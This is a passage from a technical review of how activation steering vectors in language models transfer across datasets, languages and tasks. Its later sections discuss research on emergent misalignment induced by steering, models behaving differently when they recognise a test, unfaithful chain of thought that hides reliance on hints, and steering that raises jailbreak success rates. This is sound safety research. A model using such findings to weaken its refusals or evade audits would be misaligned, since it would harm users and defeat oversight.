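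A developer whose steering vector fails cannot easily tell whether every other vector would fail too. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff et al., 2025) provides some evidence by comparing vectors built from seven types of prompt. Some types added instructions or five worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and some left out the final answer letter. The paper tested all the vectors on the same plain questions from 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. At α = 1, about a third of the answers moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets, and no prompt type was clearly better than the others.

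Braun's later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes this to the function class, arguing that adding one constant vector is too simple an operation for some behaviours. The results for the seven vectors make that plausible, but all seven were computed from differences in means, so a better constant vector could still exist. The vectors also failed on different questions. The effects of many prompt types had correlations above 0.8 across datasets, but the correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative. Two vectors with equally good average effects can therefore affect the same input differently, and the divergence in the theory measures this kind of disagreement.

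A behaviour that one vector fails to change may also respond to different settings. Tan and colleagues gave short-sightedness as an example of a dataset with two clusters. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the same dataset on a newer model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, with a tuned layer and strengths of up to 10. The share of short-sighted answers on 50 test questions rose from 24% to 98%. Still, the dataset usually matters a great deal. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, steerability on Llama and on Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.77. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) likewise reports that a measurement on a 1.5-billion-parameter model predicted steering effects on two models about five times larger, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88.

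### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

Braun and colleagues looked for warning signs in the training activations themselves. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Another is the discriminability index, d′, which measures how well the two sides separate along the vector. To compute it, project every training activation onto the line through the two means and take

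d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

where the subscripts denote activations with and without the behaviour. The three invented pairs from the first section have a directional agreement of 0.97 and a d′ of 3.9, both of which are high.

Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ each had a statistically significant correlation with larger steering effects and with a smaller share of anti-steerable questions.

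The link with effect size may arise partly because differences that point in different directions cancel some of each other out when averaged. The resulting steering vector is shorter, so adding it at α = 1 moves activations less. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. (These ratios correspond to average cosine similarities with the steering vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25, with longer differences weighted more heavily.) A short vector can't explain the reversals, however, because lengthening it would make them larger.

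The thesis adds a third sign, how quickly the vector settles as the number of pairs grows. The vectors for steerable datasets generally settled after fewer pairs. The evidence for this predictor is a visual comparison, without a correlation coefficient, and it probably adds little to directional agreement. If differences are r times as long as the steering vector and scatter around it at random, the cosine similarity after N pairs is roughly

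1 / √(1 + (r² − 1)/N)

With 15 pairs, this gives 0.91 for r = 2 and 0.71 for r = 4. With 150 pairs, it gives 0.99 and 0.95. Slow convergence is then mostly another sign that the differences are inconsistent across pairs.

Braun also projected activations onto directions chosen by two standard classifiers. Along these directions, the two classes overlapped little or not at all, even in the least steerable datasets. The model might represent the behaviour clearly in a way that the difference in means misses, or the separation might be due to chance. Braun fitted and measured the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, which are too few to rule out chance in 4,096 dimensions.

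Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, repeated the analysis on six newer models and 38 datasets. They replaced d′ with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of the activations on both sides. Depending on the model, steerability had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with this ratio and 0.63 to 0.82 with directional agreement. These figures pool many layers, so they partly reflect which layers are good for steering. After removing differences between layers, the correlations were 0.74 for the ratio and 0.68 for directional agreement. More elaborate measures of the activations' geometry did worse.

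A correlation of 0.74 accounts for about 55% of the variation, enough to rule out hopeless datasets but not to guarantee that a vector will work. It also doesn't show which inputs will fail. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that the outcome varies with the prompt and steering strength as well as the concept and model, and trains a predictor on the model's activations from early in the response.

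Hundia and colleagues tested both uses of d′, again with newer models. It worked well for choosing a layer. On multiple-choice questions, trying only the three layers with the highest d′ recovered a median of 97% of the improvement from a search over 22 layers. In free text, the median was between 90% and 100%, depending on which tokens they used to compute the vector.

They then tried to use the same geometry to check individual answers. They fed each steered answer back through the unsteered model and looked at which side of the midpoint its activation fell. On multiple-choice questions about short-sightedness, corrigibility and hallucination, where d′ was roughly 5 to 10, the side almost always matched whether the answer showed the behaviour. For sycophancy and survival instinct, where d′ was between 1.7 and 2.5, the check was close to guessing. In free text, it was unreliable for every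 method of computing the vector. Its success on some multiple-choice datasets therefore doesn't justify using it to monitor a chatbot.

Directional agreement has a further weakness, which shows up in Braun's comparison of prompt types. Adding an instruction to the training prompts made the differences agree much more. For the prompt types that had an instruction and no answer letter, ten pairs usually gave a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the final one. Yet these vectors steered no better. (The test questions had the same format as the original training prompts, which may have put the other formats at a disadvantage.)

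A likely reason is that every positive prompt in a dataset contained the same instruction, and every negative prompt contained its opposite. Each difference then includes the effect of that wording, and the differences agree partly because of it. High agreement shows that the pairs have something in common, but not necessarily the behaviour. Bhattarai and Alhanai's main support for their measures comes from artificial activations with a known behaviour direction. The signal-to-noise ratio tracked how closely the steering vector matched that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This result doesn't cover prompts with shared wording, because the other features in the simulation were random noise, unrelated to whether an activation was positive or negative.

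### Training texts that share a topic

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created the harder case by skewing the training examples toward one topic. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. They grouped the training examples into five topics and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

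One method they tested subtracts the average of all the concepts' mean activations from the target concept's mean activation. Its AxBench score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed one, on a scale from 0 to 2. The score combines ratings of how well the answer includes the concept, whether it addresses the instruction, and how fluent it is.

After the skew, the steering vector's cosine similarity with the topic's direction was 0.849, so 72% of the vector's squared length (0.849²) lay along that direction. The topic would have cancelled in the subtraction if the texts on both sides had shared it equally. Because they didn't, it remained in the vector, and the method had no way to distinguish what the target texts were about from the concept they were meant to illustrate.

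Machine learning researchers call such a feature spurious, meaning that it goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general. A vector that adds the topic along with the concept does little harm on texts like the skewed training set, because the topic is usually there already. In deployment, the user asks about something else, so the topic no longer accompanies the concept. Even if the other 28% of the vector's squared length were pure concept, and the deployment difference δ′ contained only the concept, the best possible strength would remove only 28% of the squared error in the mean. Raising α also adds more of the topic. The leftover letter in Tan and colleagues' vectors could cause the same problem, since a chat message has no options A and B.

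Xenos and colleagues' own method, contrastive covariance steering, tries to filter out such features. It works as follows:

1. Compute the mean activation for each concept, and average these means to get a common centre.
2. Take the vector from the centre to the target concept's mean.
3. Find the directions in which the target's activations spread out from the centre much more than those of the other concepts do.
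4. Project the vector onto those directions and discard the rest.

If texts for the other concepts vary in topic, step 3 tends to exclude the topic direction. With the skewed training set, the new method scored 0.543, 88% of its score with the natural mix, and its vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the topic direction. The simpler method scored 0.583 when the researchers used the topic labels to delete that direction from its vector. The new method came close to that score without using the labels.

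The filtered vector is still a single constant vector, so the hypothesis class did contain a vector that worked on the test instructions. Steering failed because the skewed examples were not enough to identify that vector, the same ambiguity as between (3, 1) and (3, −1) in the Swahili example.

No method can resolve this ambiguity from the target concept's examples alone. Contrastive covariance steering relies on texts about other concepts and on the assumption that whatever varies a lot among them is irrelevant. The assumption suited this experiment, but it can fail. If every text for the target concept were formal and every other text casual, formality would distinguish the target texts just as the concept does, and step 3 could keep it. A developer would have to notice the difference and write some casual examples of the target concept.

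Ordinary training sets may contain spurious features that nobody planted. On the full AxBench test with Gemma-2-9B, the standard difference in means scored 0.48 and the filtered vector scored 0.84. Some of that gain came from tuning two extra settings for each concept, but the filtered vector still scored 0.70 when every concept used the same settings. On personality traits, the filtered vector with shared settings scored slightly lower on this model than the standard difference in means (76.5 against 77.2 out of 100), but tuning raised its score to 82.4.

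## Tests of transfer to other tasks, datasets, languages and behaviours

Adding an instruction to every prompt changes much less than deployment does. Several studies from 2026 computed a vector in one natural setting, such as mathematics problems or audiobook recordings, and used it in another. Their scores differ in kind, so the easiest comparison is with a vector computed in the new setting:

share of the gain kept = (score with the transferred vector − unsteered score) / (score with the new setting's own vector − unsteered score)

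This extends Tan and colleagues' relative steerability to any score, and it has the same weakness when the new setting's own vector has very little effect.

### Vectors that kept working

Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Speech-Language Models*, steered language models that take audio as input. To get a vector for transcription, they gave the model the same clips with written instructions that asked either for a transcript or for something else, such as a summary or a translation. The vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token of the prompt.

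One study computed a steering vector from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings, and another from CommonVoice recordings in English, French, Arabic, Hindi and Russian. It then tested each vector on the other dataset, using the model Qwen2-Audio with no written instruction. On LibriSpeech, the CommonVoice vector gave a word error rate of 8.6%, against 8.3% for LibriSpeech's own vector. On CommonVoice, the LibriSpeech vector gave a character error rate of 38.5%, against 38.7% for CommonVoice's own. Without steering, the error rates were 240% on LibriSpeech and 160% on CommonVoice, which is possible because invented words also count as errors. A random vector of the same length did about as badly as no steering.

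Each vector kept nearly all of the gain. The test was a little easier than it looks, because Baroudi and colleagues had chosen the layer and the strength using recordings from both collections, so only the direction had to transfer. There is good reason to expect it to transfer, because the contrast lies in the instructions, which were the same for both collections, and the audio appears on both sides of the subtraction and should mostly cancel. Changing the recordings should therefore barely change δ′, the difference in means in deployment.

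Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used the same method to build a vector that changes how confident a model says it is. They asked the model each question under 11 framings, and subtracted the activations where it stated low confidence from those where it stated high confidence. The topic should largely cancel because they did this within each question. They computed the vector from MATH (mathematics problems) and used it on MMLU (general knowledge), TriviaQA (trivia) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

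On Llama-3.1-8B, the average stated confidence on MMLU was 18.7% without steering. It fell to 3.6% at α = −0.75 and rose to 76.2% at α = 0.75. The range was similar for Mistral-7B, and for both models on the other two datasets. This steering is strong, since an α of 0.75 here adds a vector three quarters as long as an average activation.

Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence rose only from 58.3% to 68.8% over the same range on MMLU. Miao and Ungar note that this model starts out more confident and so has less room to go up, but that doesn't explain why it hardly went down. In another of their experiments, where the vector was not restricted to MATH, Qwen's confidence moved by 63 points on MATH but only 12 on TruthfulQA. This model's stated confidence may be hard to shift on TruthfulQA wherever the vector comes from.

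The vector still worked on new questions in these tests, but the prompts asked only for a confidence score. When Miao and Ungar asked the model to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response, stronger steering of the confidence made the answers less accurate. They found that the directions for high confidence and correct answers have a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rates itself, but as low as −0.63 when it also solves the problem. A negative similarity means that steering towards confidence also steers away from correctness.

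### Language vectors between tasks and between languages

Models often do worse when the worked examples in a prompt are in English and the question is in another language. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, tried to close this gap with one vector per language. Each vector is the mean activation on texts in that language minus the mean on the same texts in English. Adding the vector to the model's activations, usually those on the English examples, raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in many languages, from 61.0% to 65.9%.

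They then transferred steering vectors between MGSM, MSVAMP (arithmetic word problems) and XNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Unsteered accuracy on the same test differs between rows because the rows use different languages.

| Vectors from | Used on | Unsteered | Test's own vectors | Transferred vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | XNLI | 75.2% | 75.9% | 76.0% |
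| XNLI | MGSM | 73.6% | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| MSVAMP | MGSM | 71.7% | 74.3% | 72.2% |
| MGSM | MSVAMP | 75.2% | 76.7% | 75.2% |
| XNLI | MSVAMP | 76.1% | 77.6% | 75.8% |
| MSVAMP | XNLI | 75.2% | 75.9% | 74.0% |

Kirtane and Huang conclude that the effect can generalize across most tasks, which seems to overstate their results. Transferred vectors beat the unsteered model in three of the six cases and did worse than it in two.

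Surprisingly, vectors transferred better between dissimilar datasets than between similar ones. Vectors moved between MGSM and MSVAMP, which both consist of mathematical word problems, kept a fifth of the gain in one direction and none in the other. Vectors moved between MGSM and XNLI, which have little in common, kept all of it. The numbers are small, though. MGSM has 84 test questions per language, so even the largest gain in the table, 3.4 points over seven languages, comes to 20 more right answers.

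Changing only the source of the training text also reduced the gain. Vectors from MathOctopus, another mathematics dataset, raised accuracy on MGSM from 63.5% to 65.9%, compared with 67.9% for MGSM's own vectors. That is 55% of the gain, though the paper describes the two results as close. Vectors from general-purpose translated sentences produced 20% of the gain on MGSM and 25% on MSVAMP, and lowered accuracy on XNLI from 61.4% to 58.9%.

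The most informative test steered each language with another language's vector. These results are averages over 12 languages on MGSM, with Llama:

| Vector | Accuracy | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | – |
| The language's own | 65.9% | 100% |
| The most similar language's | 63.6% | 53% |
| The least similar language's | 62.1% | 22% |
| Random, same length | 62.4% | 29% |

Vectors from more similar languages helped more on average. Accuracy on Galician was 71.4% with the Catalan vector, close to the 73.8% with its own. But accuracy on Basque fell below its unsteered level with the vector from Swahili, its nearest neighbour by this measure.

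The most important comparison is with random vectors, which contain no information about any language yet appear to keep 29% of the gain. Kirtane and Huang tried up to 96 combinations of layer, strength and position for each vector and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions, so the search could find a setting that helped by chance even for a random vector. Without the random-vector control, the 22% for distant languages would have looked like weak but real transfer.

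### When the behaviour transfers and the quality of the answer doesn't

Those experiments measured a single score. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what else changes when a vector built from English text is applied to another language. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, uses the same kind of task as AxBench and the same three ratings (concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

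The experiments covered 50 concepts on Gemma-2-2B-it, first in English and then in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The baseline for each method was the unsteered model in the same language.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |
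| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 43% |
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |

Steering with the difference in means expressed the concept just as strongly in the other languages as in English, so a developer who measured only the concept's strength would have reported perfect transfer. But the loss of relevance more than doubled, as did the loss of fluency (from 0.26 to 0.58), and more than half of the overall gain disappeared. Relevance fell more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods compared.

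The steering-induced shift is one possible explanation. If the model's activations on Korean text occupy a narrower region than those on English text, the same push moves the Korean activations further outside the range the later layers can handle. Yang and colleagues did not test this. They also chose each method's steering strength by its English score, which gives English an advantage.

The table doesn't show that more flexible methods transfer worse in general, though the affine-map example might suggest it. FLAS, which trains a network to move activations along a path, lost more than half of its concept gain, but A-PSR, which learns a direction and adjusts the strength at every token, lost none. A plain written instruction kept all of its overall gain, so the developer has reason to try one before computing anything.

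On PLUME, a benchmark for personalised writing, steering vectors built from examples with and without a preferred style can also become less effective when the model has to write summaries and emails. Some style preferences are much easier to steer than others, and combining vectors for several preferences weakens all of them.

### Varying the training tasks and the size of the shift separately

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. *DiMaS* separates two of them, using a robot simulator called LIBERO. It steers two robot-control models to move the arm more slowly, in three suites of ten tasks each (Object, Spatial and Goal), and widens the gap between training and test in four steps:

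| Setting | Training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some starting positions of one task | Other starting positions of that task |
| 2 | Some starting positions of every task in a suite | Other starting positions of those tasks |
| 3 | Some tasks in a suite | The other tasks in the suite |
| 4 | One suite | A different suite |

Settings 1 and 2 test the same thing, so the difference between them comes from the training data. Learning from many tasks gave a more stable effect than learning from one. The paper suggests that a single task covers only a small region of the activations, so the map learns features of that task along with the speed. The single-task maps also had less data, which may be part of the reason.

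Speed moved in the intended direction in every setting, including transfer to a different suite. Only two results missed the paper's significance threshold of 0.01, one in the hardest setting (p = 0.032) and one in the easiest (p = 0.09). Both came from the Goal suite, whose tasks range from pushing objects to operating a stove. The suite under test seems to have mattered at least as much as the distance from the training tasks.

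These results don't vouch for a fixed steering vector. DiMaS finds the stored training activation closest to the current one, looks up where a transport map sends it, and moves the current activation part of the way there. However unfamiliar the input, the destination is always a mix of activations seen in training. Fixed shifts gave inconsistent results even without a new task, and attempts to speed the arm up and to slow it down often changed its speed in the same direction. (The difference-in-means baseline also acted on a different part of the model, so the comparison isn't quite fair.)

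### When the setting of use matters more than the setting of training

The clearest evidence on this point comes from a study of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers want to monitor this reasoning, but models sometimes rely on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with hints towards a wrong answer, and tried to steer the models into acknowledging the hints.

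The researchers used four kinds of hint: the opinion of a Stanford professor, a block of metadata, a way to exploit the grader, and an unethical insider tip. They computed a vector for each kind on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and tested every vector on all four kinds. They also computed a vector for each of GPQA, MMLU and BBH (a mixed set of reasoning tasks), using only the professor's opinion as the hint, and tested every vector on all three datasets. Each vector is the difference between the mean activations on reasoning that mentioned the hint and on reasoning that didn't.

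Steering worked reliably only on the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. With vectors from the same dataset, the share of answers that acknowledged the professor rose from 62% to 89% on MMLU but only from 55% to 62% on GPQA. On BBH it rose by 10 points.

The effect of a transferred vector depended almost entirely on the setting where researchers used it. Across datasets, its effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the test dataset's own vector on that dataset, and of only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect on the dataset it was trained on. Across kinds of hint, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.11. On Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from BBH and MMLU had almost no effect on their own datasets but a small positive effect on GPQA. Researchers who tested these vectors only on held-out questions from the training datasets would have rejected them.

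The high correlations are partly an artefact, because each pair of results shares the same test questions and unsteered answers, so a lucky sample raises both. When Nguyen and colleagues used separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.75 across datasets and 0.41 across hints. They attribute the remaining gap to noise from the smaller samples. This is plausible for datasets but harder to establish for hints, where the effects differ little. The dataset result is also based on nine test settings, one of which (MMLU on the largest model) had a much bigger effect than the others.

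Other weaknesses make it hard to tell what caused the effect. Each vector had its own layer, chosen by a method the researchers call weak, so the influence of the layer is hard to separate from that of the dataset. A single judge model scored every answer, and nobody checked its scores against human ratings. The listed experiments also include no random vectors. This matters for the language result, because vectors that all work equally well might owe part of their effect to disturbing the activations, whatever the vector's direction.

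If the pattern does hold, divergence alone does not easily explain it, as this report's own application of the HΔH bound to these numbers shows. If every answer that doesn't acknowledge the hint counts as an error, Gemma-3 12B steered with each dataset's own vector has an error of 11% on MMLU and 38% on GPQA. The divergence between the two datasets and the joint error λ* are the same in both directions, so the bound gives the better guarantee to the vector with the lower training error, which is the MMLU vector used on GPQA.

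If transferred vectors do about as well as native ones, the MMLU vector would fail on 38% of GPQA and the GPQA vector on only 11% of MMLU, which is the opposite of the order the bound suggests. This doesn't contradict the bound, which only sets an upper limit, but a developer who used it to choose between the two vectors would pick the one that fails more often.

The joint error explains the pattern better. Each vector has a total error of 49% (11% + 38%). If no vector has a lower total, λ* is 49%, and any vector that fails on 11% of MMLU must fail on at least 38% of GPQA. Nguyen and colleagues tried four ways of building vectors, including two that optimise the vector directly, and all four had similar effects. That makes a high λ* plausible, though a better vector could still exist.

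For a developer, the practical lesson is to try a vector computed from deployment prompts before blaming a failure on transfer.

### Would measuring the divergence have helped?

None of these studies appears to have estimated the divergence between training and deployment activations before moving a vector, so they can't show whether it would have predicted the outcome. A few compared the vectors themselves. Kirtane and Huang ranked languages by the distance between their vectors, which helped on average. But Nguyen and colleagues found that the BBH vector worked on MMLU even though its cosine similarity with the MMLU vector was only 0.04. Comparing vectors also requires computing one in the new setting, which the developer might as well use instead.

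Nguyen and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell from the activations whether the model would acknowledge the hint. Their accuracy didn't predict the effect of steering across the four kinds of hint. On Gemma-3 12B, the hint with the most accurate classifier had the smallest effect. (These classifiers separate two behaviours. The divergence needs one that separates two sets of prompts.)

Testing whether estimated divergence or an upper limit on λ* better predicts a transferred vector's error would not take much work, because the chain-of-thought study already has 18 combinations of different training and test settings for each model. For each pair, someone could estimate divergence by training a classifier to tell the two settings' unsteered activations apart, and get the limit on λ* by searching for a single vector that works on both. Neither number can explain by itself why transfer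 works better in one direction than the other. The comparison would also need the test setting's own vector and several random ones. Until someone does this for a range of behaviours, any claim that divergence estimates are useful for steering remains a guess based on other kinds of classifier.

### Unwanted transfer

A steering vector can also have unintended effects on other behaviours. The best-known example comes from fine-tuning, where models trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

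In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector can do the same. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran it and the original model on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. They then added these vectors to the original model and gave it requests for harmful help from two safety benchmarks. The table shows how often the models gave coherent harmful answers on StrongREJECT, one of the two benchmarks.

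| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

The vectors came from activations on ordinary requests for code, yet they worked on requests about fraud and disinformation. The divergence between these two kinds of prompt would be close to its maximum, so unwanted effects may transfer even when divergence is high.

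Cao and colleagues report that vectors from fine-tuning on secure code did not cause comparable harm, so the harm isn't just the result of perturbing the activations. It also depends on the steering strength, α. In one series on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of coherent harmful answers was 0.3% at α = 1 and 37.4% at α = 2.5. It fell to zero by α = 5, but only because nearly all the output was incoherent. A developer who tested at α = 1 and later raised the strength could miss the problem.

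Whether the steered models are misaligned in general is less clear. Earlier work distinguishes emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals, since some affected models still refuse direct requests but give disturbing answers to open questions. Both benchmarks here consist of harmful requests, so weaker refusal could account for much of the result.

If unwanted behaviour spreads, can a developer predict how far? Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a surprisingly regular pattern in fine-tuned models. They trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medical advice, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others, such as advice on home repairs. For each pair of domains, the rates followed

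Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With invented values of a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to half of the medical questions would do so for 31% of the repair questions. At 84% on the medical questions, the prediction is 54%.

Models of different sizes and from different developers fell close to the same line. When the line was fitted without one model, it explained a median of 94% of the variance in that model's rates for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. This method requires measurements from other models in the new domain, but no estimate of divergence.

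This needn't conflict with the chain-of-thought study, where the effect in training predicted almost nothing. Mukherjee and colleagues held the two domains fixed and varied how thoroughly the models learned the behaviour, while Nguyen and colleagues varied the settings. The values of a and b depend on the pair of domains, so a line fitted for one pair needn't hold for another.

Fine-tuning results don't always apply to steering, either. Training only three late layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice. For medical and home-repair advice, b was 0.37 for late layers and 0.63 for early ones. Mukherjee and colleagues then steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with vectors from its unsafe version, one layer at a time. Steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and b did not fall with depth. Choosing a late layer therefore doesn't seem to keep a steering vector's effect narrow.

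### Steering in audits

Transfer also matters when an auditor uses steering to test a model. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The auditor could try to remove this awareness with a vector computed from contrastive prompts, some describing a test and others a real deployment. These prompts state the difference openly, so the audit is valid only if the vector also works on realistic tests, which don't state that they are tests.

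If the steered model behaves as well as before, either awareness of the test made no difference or the vector failed to transfer, and the auditor can't tell which from the behaviour alone. Checking whether the model still writes that it suspects a test is not enough, because steering can change what a model writes about a cue without changing how it acts on the cue. In the chain-of-thought study, steering made Gemma-3 12B mention the professor's hint more often on GPQA, but the share of answers that followed the hint hardly changed. Similarly, a vector might stop the model from writing that it suspects a test without changing how that suspicion affects its behaviour.

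Bad behaviour under steering is also hard to interpret. The vector may have exposed how the model behaves when it believes it is unobserved, or it may have directly weakened the model's refusals, as the insecure-code vectors seem to have done. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the activations at all. Vectors for unrelated concepts would be a stricter control.

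A more direct check is to train a copy of the model to misbehave only when it classifies its input as real use, and then see whether steering with the vector produces that behaviour in the realistic test. The result may not transfer to the original model, because the copy may distinguish tests from real use differently.

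## Tests of steered models under adversarial prompts

A steering vector can have its intended effect on every new prompt and still make the model less safe. Suppose a developer uses one to stop a chatbot from refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The vector should work on new questions of this kind without making the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when an attacker has disguised them to get past the model's safety training (a jailbreak).

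In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) measured these effects separately. They treated refusing harmful requests as a control property, a behaviour related to the steered one that steering should leave unchanged. Earlier studies mostly checked whether steered models still wrote fluently and did well on standard benchmarks. A few checked control properties, but almost never on inputs that differed from the training prompts.

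### Fewer needless refusals, weaker resistance to jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé steered four open chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, learning each intervention from 256 examples. Four of their five methods add a vector to the activations. One uses the difference in means, one uses the weights of a linear classifier, one optimises the vector to make the wanted responses likely, and one combines classification with that optimisation. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, finds a direction for needless refusals, reduces its overlap with the direction for justified refusals, and removes the result from the activations.

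All five methods were designed to preserve justified refusals. For the four that add a vector, the examples of wanted behaviour included harmful requests paired with refusals. The researchers also chose α to maximize the gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. They then tested the steered models on plain harmful requests and on 100 such requests combined with each of 25 published jailbreaks.

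| Model | Suspicious-sounding harmless requests answered | Safe responses, plain harmful requests | Safe responses, jailbreaks | Safe responses, jailbreaks (partial orthogonalisation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 43% → 58% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen 7B | 52% → 86% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama 3B | 64% → 95% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma 2B | 35% → 54% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% | 60% → 50% |

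Except in the last column, the figures are for the difference in means. The harmless requests came from a different dataset than the training examples, so the intended effect did transfer. Across all methods and models, safety on plain harmful requests never fell by more than 10 points. Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations, by 5 to 30 points. (The paper's text gives drops of 35% to 55% for Llama 8B. Those are relative to the unsteered rate, and amount to 19 to 30 points.)

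The protective examples did little to help the difference in means. Its losses under jailbreaks on the four models were 28, 17, 9 and 16 points without them and 28, 16, 15 and 16 with them. They did help the directly optimised vectors, reducing their average loss from 22.5 points to about 12. But with the protective examples, those vectors no longer reduced needless refusals on the new dataset for three of the four models.

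In the other task, faithfulness to context, the researchers steered models to trust a supplied passage when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The control property was answering correctly from memory when there was no passage. When steered with the difference in means, Qwen 7B followed the passage 80% of the time, up from 55%, and its accuracy without a passage hardly changed (42% to 40%). The researchers then supplied passages that were on the right topic but didn't answer the question, such as one about the 1996 basketball championship for a question about 1994. Accuracy fell from 25% to 4% on Qwen 7B, from 22% to 4% on Llama 3B and from 14% to 1% on Gemma 2B.

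That failure can happen without an attacker, since a search tool can easily return an irrelevant passage. Every passage in the training examples contained the answer the developer wanted, so following any passage would fit the examples as well as following only relevant ones. Adding irrelevant passages to the training examples might fix this, but Goyal and Daumé didn't test it.

### Vectors made for harmless purposes

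In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two steering vectors from harmless data only. One came from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with a compliant reply and a refusal. The other came from 400 instructions with and without a request to answer in JSON.

The compliance vector reduced Llama-3-8B's refusals on 100 harmless test prompts from two to zero, but raised the share of plain harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 2% to 38.5%. (Another table in the paper gives these rates as 4% and 36%.) The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON on Llama-2-7B from 61% to 74%, but also raised harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%.

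Refusal of plain requests held up much better in Goyal and Daumé's experiments, probably because they chose α to protect it. Xiong and colleagues applied their compliance vector at nine layers and looked for a strength that kept answer quality high and refusals of harmful questions low, so the damage isn't purely a side effect of harmless tuning.

They also ran attacks that keep revising a request in response to the steered model's replies. The strongest succeeded on 77% of requests to unsteered Llama-2-7B, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often against the steered model, but they were tested on only 50 requests, and with the JSON vector they succeeded on two and three more requests than without steering.

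The paper describes steering as a force multiplier for attacks, but whether it is one depends on how the effect is measured. On Llama-3-8B, the compliance vector raised the success rate by 32 percentage points without an attack (4% to 36%) and by 20 points with one (73% to 93%). But the share of requests the model resisted fell by a third without the attack and by about three quarters with it.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested contrastive activation addition on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and short-sightedness, none meant to affect refusal. On plain harmful requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points. Under two simple attack templates, some vectors raised the rate by more than 30 points, and the largest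 increase was 57.

The average effects were smaller than these extremes. Across all nine behaviours and every strength tested, steering changed the success rate on Qwen 14B by an average of 3 points for plain requests and by 21 and 16 points under the two templates. On Qwen 3B the averages were 4, 1 and 3 points, so the templates didn't increase the effect there. Some vectors also made attacks less successful, by up to 50 points. One of these was a vector for coordinating with other AI systems, which would not be a sensible choice as a safety measure.

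### Why disguised requests get through

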